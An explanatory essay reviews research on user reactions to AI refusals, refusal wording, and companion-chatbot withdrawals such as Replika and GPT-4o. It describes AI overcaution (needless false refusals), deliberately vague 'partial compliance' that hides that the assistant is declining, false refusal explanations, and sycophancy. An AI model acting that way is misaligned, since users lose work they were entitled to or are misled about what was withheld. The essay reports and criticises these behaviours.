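A Chatbot Arena user can see what a refusal withheld because the other model's answer appears beside it. The office worker sees only her own agent's reply and may not know whether any agent would have written the section. Votes also show which reply people preferred, but not how strongly. A refusal would get no votes whether every voter slightly preferred the other model's answer or hated the refusal.

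The visitors had also chosen to spend time comparing language models, and a bad answer had no consequences for them. The data date from 2024 at the latest, so the models are roughly from the generation of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The exact percentages may not apply to current assistants, which can look up a gold price and may refuse different things.

The evidence that users prefer getting an answer is stronger than the evidence that they react differently to ethical and technical refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on styles of refusal, also found that people preferred full compliance to every kind of refusal tested. The less certain difference could still give a company a reason to present an ethical refusal as a technical one. The office worker might then waste an afternoon trying to get the agent access to records that it was never going to discuss.

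### A false answer or no answer

A vote for an answer doesn't show whether the answer was true, so Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared refusals with both true and false answers in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 American adults 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. Replies appeared on screen as if an AI were typing them, but the researchers had prepared them in advance using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

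Excluding refusals, half of the replies were true and half were false, and participants did not know that the researchers had included false ones. One question was whether American lawyers may lie for their clients. The true reply was that they may not, and the false reply was that they may exaggerate details if it helps the case.

Nahar and colleagues divided the participants into five groups of about 120. One group got no refusals, and the others got two or four, with or without a reason. The basic refusal was "I'm unable to answer that question." When the AI gave a reason, it said it had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with every reply from 1 to 5, and also how accurate each answer seemed.

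The table shows each group's average satisfaction. Nahar and colleagues report the overall averages for the groups with no refusals and with two explained refusals. The other three can be calculated from the figures in their rows.

| Refusals among the 18 replies | True answers | False answers | Refusals | All 18 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – | 3.38 |
| Two, without a reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 | 3.13 |
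| Two, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 | 3.21 |
| Four, without a reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 | 2.91 |
| Four, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 | 2.98 |

Participants in every group that got refusals were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The averages imply accuracy ratings of about 3.9 for true answers and 3.1 for false ones, so many of the false answers must have seemed fairly plausible. The higher satisfaction therefore doesn't mean that participants knowingly preferred a falsehood to a refusal.

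The wording of the question probably lowered the scores for refusals, since it asked how satisfied people were with "the AI's answer" and a refusal doesn't contain one. When Nahar and colleagues later asked whether participants would rather get some answer than none, the average was 3.03 out of five, almost exactly neutral. People seem more tolerant of refusals in principle than when they have just received one.

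### When reasons help

Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 among participants who got two refusals. Among those who got four, it rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. The gain was clearly larger with two refusals. Nahar and colleagues conclude that a reason can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for repeated failures to answer. Another possible explanation is that participants who got four refusals saw each of the two reasons twice, and the second time it may have looked like a stock phrase.

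The researchers assigned the reasons for refusal themselves, regardless of whether a model could answer the question. All the questions had known answers, yet people were more satisfied when the AI claimed to have found too little information. A company therefore can't use satisfaction ratings to check whether its assistant's explanations are true. A false explanation may please users just as much and send them looking for information the assistant already had.

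Refusals could lower satisfaction even if they replaced only false answers. The assistant that never refused gave nine true answers and nine false ones. If it had replaced two of the false answers with explained refusals, and people had rated each kind of reply as they did in the experiment, average satisfaction would have fallen from about 3.38 to 3.26.

Users' dislike of refusals matters because developers often train models to produce replies that people rate highly. Nahar and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850. One reply is "State College", which is wrong, and the other is that the model isn't confident enough to answer. If raters prefer the wrong answer because it is definite, training on their ratings will encourage the model to guess.

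Users still have a fair complaint if an assistant refuses too often, however accurate its answers are. Nahar and colleagues cite a test by Bang and colleagues in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest rate of false answers on the questions it attempted, but declined 57 percent of the questions it should have answered.

### People who want a definite answer

Some people find open questions more uncomfortable than others do. Psychologists call the desire for a definite answer the need for cognitive closure. Nahar and colleagues measured it by giving participants six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain," and asking how well each one described them.

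Participants rated answers about 1.9 points above refusals, whether their need for closure was low, average or high. But when they rated the AI as a whole, participants whose need for closure was one standard deviation above average rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did, on a five-point scale. For people with an average or low need for closure, there was no clear difference.

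People with a high need for closure were also slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need. If an assistant guesses so that it can always answer people who dislike uncertainty, it will give more false answers to users who are less likely to notice them. Nahar and colleagues suggest giving these users clearer explanations or next steps, without lowering the standard for answering.

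### Do refusals earn trust?

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that an assistant gains credibility for its answers by refusing some questions, as a doctor might by admitting that she doesn't know something. Participants rated the answers as no more accurate, and thought the AI no more confident in them, when it refused some questions than when it refused none. Giving reasons for the refusals made no difference to the accuracy ratings either.

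Refusals didn't clearly harm the AI's reputation. At the end, participants rated it on 13 measures, including how competent, trustworthy and useful it seemed and whether they would use it again. The five groups' average ratings did not differ significantly. Nahar and colleagues mention earlier research with a similar result, in which people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always made a prediction.

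However, participants had little reason to trust the refusing AI more, because half of its answers were false, just like those of the AI that never refused. The session lasted about 17 minutes, little depended on the answers, and participants learned which ones were true only at the end. A fairer test would use an assistant that refuses mainly when it would otherwise be wrong, and would let people discover over weeks how reliable its answers are. Pasch suggests that admitting a limitation might increase trust in fields such as health and law, but the Chatbot Arena data can't confirm this.

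### When a chatbot disagrees

If people dislike refusals partly because they feel judged, they should also react badly to an assistant that answers fully but tells them they are wrong. An experiment at the University of Michigan suggests that they do. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), an article supplied by the university, describes the work of Atakan Atamer and colleagues. They gave 482 American adults one of three dilemmas about handling a conflict between a partner and family, forgiving a partner who had cheated, or telling a group of friends about a preference the friends didn't share. Participants made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then received an AI response that supported or challenged their reasoning.

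People became more confident in their choice when the AI supported it, but they did not become significantly less confident when the AI challenged it. People the AI disagreed with were more likely to see it as machine-like and unable to understand emotions, and were less interested in using it for similar conversations. They may have decided it was only a machine so they could dismiss what it said, or the challenge may have seemed cold. The dilemmas had no correct answer, so people who kept their original opinion weren't necessarily wrong.

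Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes another experiment, by Braden Hall and William Hart. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that affirmed their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the affirming chatbot more and were keener to use it again. But those who talked to the challenging one felt they learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model had much the same effects as the affirming one.

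Agreement can also do harm. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did, including when the actions were deceptive or illegal. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with an overly agreeable model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it. They still trusted and preferred that model. An assistant that always agreed with the user would probably get high satisfaction ratings while giving worse advice.

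An AI that disagrees with people can still change their minds. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to persuade people while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. Tomaino's explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind but don't expect to change an AI's, so they argue less. Arguing makes people think of more reasons for what they already believe, so those who argue less are easier to persuade.

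This advantage disappeared when people could only read a message and not reply. The advantage may therefore be consistent with the Michigan result, if participants there couldn't discuss the AI's challenge with it. The subject could matter too, since people may give up an opinion about morning exercise more easily than a decision about a partner who cheated. If users also think of an AI's refusals as fixed, some may accept a mistaken refusal that they would have disputed if it came from a colleague, although Tomaino's experiments didn't test this.

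## How the wording of a refusal changes the reaction

An AI agent that refuses to write a report section on staff departures could do so in five words. It could also give a reason, apologize, offer an alternative, or avoid the subject without saying so. The office worker who asked for the section doesn't get it in any of these cases, but experiments show that the wording greatly affects how people rate the reply. It is less clear how much weight a company should give those ratings when deciding how its assistant will refuse.

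### Why people soften a refusal

Someone turning down a colleague's request to cover a Saturday shift is more likely to say "Sorry, I promised to take my son to a match, but I could do Sunday" than just "no". The longer reply expresses regret, gives a reason and offers an alternative.

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the standard explanation in *Politeness* (1987). They divided face into positive face, the wish for approval, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. The regret protects the asker's positive face by showing that her colleague would have liked to help. The reason also protects it by putting the blame on the match. The offer of Sunday restores some of the freedom that the refusal took away.

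Li and colleagues note that softening a refusal with an apology or explanation makes the speaker lose some face, and that a suggestion can itself be an imposition. For example, someone who was refused Saturday off may not welcome advice on planning her weekends better.

Brown and Levinson also proposed a rough way to judge how threatening an act is, and so how much softening it needs:

W = D + P + R

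In the formula W = D + P + R, W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between the two people, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition their culture considers the act to be. Nobody measures these in units, and the formula just means that the three factors add up, so an employee should take more care when she refuses her director than when she refuses a friend. It is hard to know what value P should have for an AI agent, which has no job to lose but which the worker can switch off.

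The formula also gives little guidance on requests that deserve a blunt answer. In *Tact in Noncompliance* (2019), Jackson, Wen and Williams argued that a robot's refusal should pose a greater threat to the person's face, or public self-image, when the command is more seriously wrong. In their experiment, people liked the robot less when its refusal didn't fit the seriousness of the command, and they found it too polite, too direct or too harsh.

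An assistant can match the bluntness of a refusal to the seriousness of the request only if it knows how serious the request is. A notary and an identity thief might both ask which documents prove someone's identity. A reply blunt enough for the thief would insult the notary, and the assistant often has only the question to judge by.

### One refusal in five styles

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment with language models, compared four styles of denying a request, called baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. One study covered requests the model was unable to fulfil, and the other covered requests its policies did not allow. People found the baseline denial, which was brief and gave no reason, more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than the others. They generally liked the diverting style.

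In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues adapted three of these styles and added a fourth, partial compliance, which earlier research had hardly described. They compared all four with a complete answer. The examples below, whose details are invented, show how the reporting agent might use each style.

| Style | What the agent might write |
|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I can't write that section." |
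| Refusal with an explanation | "I can't write that section, because it would reveal private information about your colleagues." |
| Redirection | "I can't go into staff departures, but I can suggest some guides to reporting on turnover." |
| Partial compliance | "Staff turnover can reflect many factors, including pay, workload and career plans. Many organizations review these patterns regularly." |
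| Full compliance | "Five people left this quarter. Two retired, two joined a competitor and one left because of illness." |

Only full compliance gives the worker what she asked for, but it also reveals a colleague's illness to everyone who reads the report. Of the other four replies, only the partial one contains no mention of a limit.

### What 480 people thought of the styles

Zheng and colleagues recruited 480 people in the United States. Each person used four chatbots, one for each of four sensitive areas: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. The researchers adapted these areas from *The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). That paper also lists other requests that a model should not simply carry out, such as incomplete ones, but the experiment left those out. The best reply to an incomplete request is probably a question, which is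 not one of the five styles.

With each chatbot, participants saw two questions, each with a motive to adopt. For the question about identity documents, the harmless motive was to prepare a client for a meeting with a notary, and the harmful one was to impersonate someone. The chatbot received only the question, and GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. In one group, the chatbots fully answered the questions with a harmless motive and declined the others. In the other group, they did the reverse.

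Each participant therefore saw four full answers and one example of each other style, for a total of 3,840 replies. They rated each reply on several seven-point scales. Each average below is the estimate for full compliance plus that style's estimated effect.

| Style | Satisfaction | Frustration | Transparency | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.35 | 5.96 |
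| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 4.41 | 5.34 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.25 | 4.51 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 3.58 | 4.25 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 2.72 | 3.60 |

A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41 points, about 41 percent as much. The proportion was similar for frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. Adding an explanation raised satisfaction by less than a point but increased transparency much more.

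Redirection did no better than an explanation, even though people in the earlier experiment had liked the diverting style. The difference may be due to the questions. Someone who asks for classic jokes may find it more insulting than helpful when the chatbot steers her towards a safer topic.

Satisfaction depended most on whether people thought the reply matched their expectations about how much the chatbot should share. This fits expectancy violations theory but is weak evidence for it, because participants answered the question about expectations after they had seen the reply. Someone pleased with an answer may have decided it was what she had expected.

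The style of a reply also strongly predicted how ethically appropriate people thought it was, while the motive they had adopted made almost no difference. So if a company asks users whether a refusal was right, their answers may mainly reflect whether they liked it.

### The effect of a harmful motive

Zheng and colleagues conclude that people with harmful motives reacted worse to refusals than people with harmless ones. The figures in their own regression suggest the opposite for open refusals. The regression includes a term for whether the chatbot's reply suited the motive, but in this design the style and the motive together determine that term. The separate coefficients therefore mean little until they are added up. The sums, assuming groups of equal size, give these average satisfaction ratings:

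| Style | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People playing someone with bad intentions were somewhat more tolerant of a flat refusal or an explanation, presumably because they could see why the chatbot might decline. For them, the advantage of partial compliance over a flat refusal was also smaller, at 1.7 points instead of 2.4.

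Participants still liked full compliance best. They even rated it more ethically appropriate than any kind of refusal, at about 5.8 compared with 5.2 for partial compliance. At first sight, this suggests that people think an assistant should help with wrongdoing.

The materials make the result less alarming. Zheng and colleagues worded every question neutrally and checked that no reply contained anything harmful. Participants playing a would-be impostor, for example, learned which documents people use to prove their identity, which any bank will tell its customers. The researchers also could not check whether participants stayed in their roles. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how people would react if an assistant gave real help to an actual criminal.

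The same materials probably exaggerate how much people dislike refusals. One question was "How do vaccines work?" Few assistants would refuse to answer that, and almost anyone would be annoyed if one did. Most refusals in the experiment were in effect false refusals, so the ratings apply best when an assistant has misjudged an innocent question. Each exchange also ended after one reply, so participants couldn't argue, reword the question or discover later that an answer was too vague to use.

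### Scores from reward models

Developers might expect their models to learn partial compliance if people prefer it. Training often uses a reward model, a program that scores possible replies so that the language model learns to produce higher-scoring ones. Zheng and colleagues had five reward models score replies in all five styles, and asked GPT-4o to judge them too.

Reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the refusal styles. When the request came with a harmful motive, some gave their top score to a flat refusal, and the nine language models tested also rarely used partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue partial compliance, the style people prefer, and that this partly explains why assistants seldom use it.

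The scores varied a good deal, however. For the harmless-looking questions, most reward models gave higher scores to full and partial compliance, but gave higher scores to flat refusals and explanations once the researchers added a harmful motive. For a second set of 440 questions that looked harmful, two reward models scored full compliance highest whatever the motive. Training the same assistant with different reward models could produce quite different refusals.

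Reward models "undervalue" deliberately vague replies only if users' ratings are the right standard. Such a reply is a poor answer if the request is innocent and an unclear refusal if it isn't, so a low score could be justified. Training a model to be deliberately vague might also teach it to be vague elsewhere, although Zheng and colleagues did not test this.

### Refusals that apologize and moralize

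Real refusals often mix several styles. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) analyzed the language chatbots use when they decline requests as unsafe. The replies tended to open with an apology and then make the matter more serious by telling the user what is "important" and "not appropriate". The reporting agent might write, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with this. It's important to respect your colleagues, and asking why they left is not appropriate." This reply protects the worker's positive face with an apology, then damages it by reprimanding them.

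Li and colleagues counted such features separately. Their classification has three layers: whether the model did what the user asked, what reason it gave if it didn't, and how it worded the refusal. A single refusal can therefore count as apologetic, judgmental and helpful at once. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand. GPT-5.5 labelled all 3,200 and mostly agreed with them.

The models gave an ethical reason in 70 percent of refusals, gave no reason in 23 percent, and cited a policy in only 6 percent. In 90 percent of refusals they said outright that they would not do the task, and none of the models used hedges such as "I don't think I can". They explained themselves before refusing only 3 percent of the time, whereas people often give the reason first to prepare the listener. The models offered some other kind of help in 55 percent of refusals and provided it in 39 percent.

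OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4 percent or fewer. The newer models' refusals continued to include moral judgments. Some other models still combine moral judgments with apologies, and the larger of two Qwen models apologized in 61 percent of its refusals.

A sympathetic refusal can also imply a judgment of the user. When a user asked how to paralyze someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 apologized, refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they had thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues interpret this kind of concern as suggesting that the user is ill, which could provoke the user as much as a rebuke would.

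That criticism may be too harsh, since the request left little room for an innocent interpretation. If the robot experiment's findings also apply to AI assistants, a firm and openly moral refusal suits a request this serious. The criticism is stronger for self-harm, where about 40 percent of refusals still described the request as wrong. People considering self-harm often feel ashamed already, and clinical guidance advises helpers not to judge them. Li and colleagues studied only what models wrote, so their figures can't show how users felt.

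### Should an assistant use the style people prefer?

It is tempting to go straight from the ratings to a recommendation. Zheng and colleagues come close to doing so when they describe partial compliance as a design philosophy that respects users' autonomy while keeping them safe. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. People rate partial compliance higher than any open refusal.
2. They would also do so in real use, with requests that an assistant has good reason to decline.
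3. They would still do so if they knew what the reply had left out.
4. An assistant should decline in whichever way people rate highest.

The experiment supports the claim about ratings well, because the differences were large and consistent across all the scales. It supports the claim about real use much less, because the questions were innocent and nobody needed the answers. Someone with a report due that afternoon may find a vague paragraph about turnover less adequate than a survey participant would.

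Nobody has tested whether people would still prefer partial compliance if they knew the chatbot was leaving something out. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". They instructed GPT-4o not to say that it was refusing or holding back, and they describe the result as "an illusion of compliance". People may have rated it highly partly because they thought the chatbot was doing its best.

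Participants' transparency ratings suggest that many didn't notice the chatbot was declining when it partially complied. On average, they rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than a refusal with an explanation (4.41 against 4.25), even though the chatbot concealed that it was declining in the first case and openly said so, with its reasons, in the second. A company that relied on such ratings to check whether its assistant was open with users would conclude that the partial replies were open enough.

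The last premise is the weakest. If a company chose replies by ratings alone, its assistant would never refuse anything, because people liked full compliance best even when playing someone with harmful intentions. A defender can reply that the company should first rule out dangerous replies, then choose whichever of the rest people like best. This is sensible, but it puts safety before satisfaction, and someone who accepts that has no obvious reason to put satisfaction before honesty.

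Honesty in a refusal matters because users act on what they believe. Every sentence in the vague paragraph about turnover may be true, but the worker can still come away thinking that the agent tried to write the section and that there was nothing more to say. She may send the report to her director or conclude that the company keeps no turnover figures. After an open refusal, even a curt one, she would know to ask human resources.

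One defence of partial compliance is that people do it too, to be polite. Zheng and colleagues similarly compare it to the tactics people use to spare each other's feelings. The comparison works only if the listener can recognize the tactic. When a guest says "Interesting flavour" about a terrible soup, few would call it lying, and the host usually knows what it means. But assistants also write general paragraphs when they are trying to help, so the user can't tell an evasion from an ordinary weak answer.

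### Saying what the reply leaves out

The most promising reply to the honesty objection is that an assistant can be open about limiting its help. The reporting agent could write, "Five people left this quarter, compared with three last quarter. I've left out their reasons because those are private. The human resources director decides who can see them." The worker gets useful figures and knows what is missing and whom to ask.

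It is unclear whether people would like a labelled partial answer as much as an unlabelled one. If partial compliance did well because it contained relevant information, the labelled version should keep most of the benefit. If it did well because nobody noticed a refusal, the label would remove much of the benefit. Votes on Chatbot Arena support the first explanation, since answers with an ethical disclaimer lost far fewer votes than ethical refusals did. Redirection also declined openly and got low ratings, but this is weak evidence for the second explanation because redirection only pointed people to something else, while the labelled version would contain part of the answer.

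Researchers could settle this by adding a sixth style to the experiment that gives the same general information as partial compliance, plus one sentence on what it leaves out. They should also tell all participants afterwards what each reply withheld and ask them to rate it again. If the ratings for partial compliance fell sharply, that would show the original ratings had depended on people not knowing what was withheld.

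Labeling an omission carries a risk when the user is dangerous. Someone who asks how to make a poison learns something if the assistant names the exact step it left out. The assistant can limit this risk by saying that it has left something out without describing it. The label needs careful wording even when the request is harmless. For example, "I've left out the medical reasons" would tell a worker more than she should know.

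### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about declining

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave, warned against needless flat refusals from the start. *Introducing the Model Spec* gives the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. The good reply lists some methods, and the bad one is "I can't help with that."

Later versions of OpenAI's Model Spec have put more emphasis on openness about limits. An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current version, announced on 29 October in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups its guidance under five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this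 value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A reply that pretends to answer a question is hard to reconcile with being truthful about what the model does.

*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Spec also drops most of its style rules. The wording of a refusal may therefore depend more on the model's own judgment. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the revised text does tell the model to offer safer alternatives where needed, and it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That warning is about interpreting instructions, but it would apply equally to an agent that decides, without telling the worker, that a paragraph of generalities will do.

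OpenAI's training methods bring its models closer to partial compliance. The company's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training based on whether the reply is safe, rather than on whether the request should be answered or refused. The model learns to be as helpful as it can within the safety rules. This suits the question about identity documents, because the model doesn't have to guess who is asking. When OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5, it said that the model might answer only part of a question, or answer only at a high level. It also said that if the model had to refuse, it should explain why and suggest alternatives. A high-level answer would be partial compliance unless it mentioned its limits.

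Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude can help with part of a task but should be open about declining the rest. It calls handing over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise a form of dishonesty. Claude doesn't always have to give its reasons, but it should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere.

Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character and virtue, and he thinks the difference has grown with the latest update. The two approaches handle refusals in much the same way. Under either one, the reporting agent could tell the office worker how many people left and keep their reasons private, as long as it told her it was leaving something out.

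## Refusals from an assistant used as a confidant or companion

When the reporting agent declines to write about staff departures, the office worker loses one section of her report, but she can still get the figures from human resources. Suppose she then goes home and tells a chatbot that she has hardly slept since her father died, and after half an hour it replies, "I can't continue this conversation." She wanted someone to listen, and she can't finish the conversation in another program. Because she has just said something private, she may take the refusal as a reaction to her rather than to a request.

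Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the distress that an abrupt refusal can cause "abrupt refusal secondary harm", because a safety measure meant to prevent one harm causes another. They think a scripted refusal feels more like being suddenly dropped by a therapist, which professional ethics forbids as abandonment, than like having a therapist call for emergency help. A therapist who calls for help may also override the client's wishes, but she explains what she is doing and stays involved. Ni and Yang admit that a chatbot and its user lack the shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability of therapy. Their paper makes an argument and contains no new data.

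Some of this distress could be ordinary disappointment described in strong words. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) tried to separate disappointment from grief by asking 120 users of Replika, an app that provides an AI friend or partner, to imagine losing it forever, and then losing other things they liked. On average, users expected to be about as disappointed to lose Replika as their favourite app (both about 75 out of 100). But they expected to mourn Replika (64) more than a favourite app, car or brand, though less than a pet (75). The participants came from Replika's official online communities, and about half saw their Replika as a partner, so the results describe committed users predicting their own feelings.

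### Five phases of a refusal

Tang and colleagues studied refusals and what happens before and after them. In August 2025, they surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 Americans who used language models for mental health support. They then interviewed ten professionals and six users.

In the survey, people read about refusals and rated their psychological effects on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals' ratings averaged 4.07 and users' averaged 3.64, both close to neutral. With so few people and such varied ratings, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) more favourably than the short-term ones (3.49).

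Only 13 of the 32 users had themselves been refused while seeking support. The scenarios came from news reports and Reddit, where people are more likely to describe a bad experience than a good one, so the ratings can't show how harmful refusals usually are. Notably, the ratings still averaged close to neutral even though most of the refusals came from complaints.

The interviews led Tang and colleagues to divide the experience into five phases.

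| Phase | What users described | What users or professionals suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations form | U1 began with administrative tasks and moved on to very personal conversations after a parent died. | Explain the assistant's limits before people confide in it. |
| The assistant judges a message to be risky | U5 remarked that alcohol tired him more as he aged, and the assistant told him to see a doctor. | Ask what the user means before refusing. |
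| It words the refusal | U1 felt ashamed when it said she had brought up something inappropriate. | Attribute the limit to the system, and let the user keep talking. |
| It refers the user elsewhere | U5 felt infantilized. U1 feared that calling a crisis line could bring the police. | Offer a choice of services that suit the user's circumstances. |
| The aftermath | U2 came to accept the refusal, U6 switched to Gemini, and U3 still felt that nobody could help. | Check in later and help the user reach a person. |

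The first phase probably affects all the others. U2, who thought of ChatGPT as a friend, said that when it stopped talking to him, "I felt like I was losing a friend." A therapist reduces the risk of such a shock by telling new clients which disclosures would force her to act. Tang and colleagues argue that evaluators should take this history into account. The same refusal is a different outcome if the system explained its limits in advance than if it encouraged intimacy and then withdrew.

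Suggestions for gentler wording can conflict with honesty. U1 liked that Replika responded to some subjects by saying it was still learning how to talk about them. If the company has decided that Replika won't discuss a subject, this reply presents a policy as a temporary lack of skill. U1 had also come to prefer blunt refusals to disguised ones because she could tell when a blunt one happened.

Most of the professionals supported referring people to human help, though one said a bare crisis number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". U2 was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided it had been right. But he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, and the same advice may be much less useful to someone who turned to a chatbot because she couldn't afford a therapist.

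*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeats a refusal word for word, the conversation stalls and the user either escalates or leaves. The paper recommends instead acknowledging the person's point of view and suggesting a next step. A therapist can repair the relationship at the next appointment, as one professional told Tang and colleagues, but a chatbot may have no record of what went wrong.

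### Replika's change in 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that the app exposed minors to sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play, a subscription feature, for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had previously flirted back now refused, replying, "let's change the subject."

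Users described heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later, on 24 March, the company let only people who had joined before February return to their original Replikas.

De Freitas and colleagues explain the reaction as "identity discontinuity", the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person largely by moral character and personality, and less by memory. A companion that turns cold may therefore seem to be gone, even if it remembers every conversation. This helps explain why a refusal can hurt more than the loss of a feature. A user whose companion used to discuss sex may conclude that it has rejected her or that something has replaced it, while a user whose companion never did so just learns about a limit.

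The researchers analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad. In 60, users linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 they described its total loss. Posts containing terms linked to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but the 63 were only 0.65 percent of the posts written after the change. Reddit posts can't show how many users suffered, since the most upset were probably the most likely to write, but many of those who wrote said themselves what had upset them.

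An experiment gives better evidence about cause, although participants only imagined the change. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. When the companion stayed the same, expected mourning averaged 8 out of 100. When it turned cold and rejected them, the average was 51, and an option to return to the old version reduced this to 39. When nothing had changed, the same option raised expected mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference.

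In another experiment, the companion gained abilities that let it love more than 600 other users at once. People expected to mourn more after this change (40) than if nothing had changed (14). A company that checks only whether an update improves a companion's abilities could therefore miss why people are upset.

The evidence on reversing changes is mixed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), an analysis of AI companion communities, finds that users who think a change is reversible can get stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who end the relationship themselves show more closure. This may be compatible with the favourable evidence, because a working button that restores the old version resolves the uncertainty that a rumour of its return would prolong.

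### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Many complained that ChatGPT no longer felt like the same companion. One user, who called the assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from a campaign to restore an AI model. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work or other practical uses, such as running a creative business. About 6 percent expressed both.

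Losing the choice of model seems to have provoked a separate complaint. Posts that mentioned this loss were nearly twice as likely as other posts to talk about users' rights (28 percent versus 15 percent), but any difference in expressions of grief or betrayal could be due to chance. Lai connects this pattern with psychological reactance, the urge to resist when someone takes away a freedom. The link between choice and rights may partly reflect vocabulary, since complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, which can't represent everyone who lost access.

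*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Reddit reactions to the two events. Both caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often wrote that their companion was completely gone. They may have reacted differently because Replika was marketed as a companion, or because it rejected users' advances while ChatGPT mainly changed its manner. In both groups, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health.

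OpenAI later retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT permanently on 13 February 2026, after announcing the date in January (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms the retirement. The company acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth, but said that newer models let people adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounds, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

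Developers kept access longer through OpenAI's programming interface. The oldest version was due to close on 23 October, and OpenAI has scheduled the remaining text versions to shut down on 14 January 2027. The campaign continues, according to a Chinese technology report, 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). In October, one supporter asked OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that people could run it without the company.

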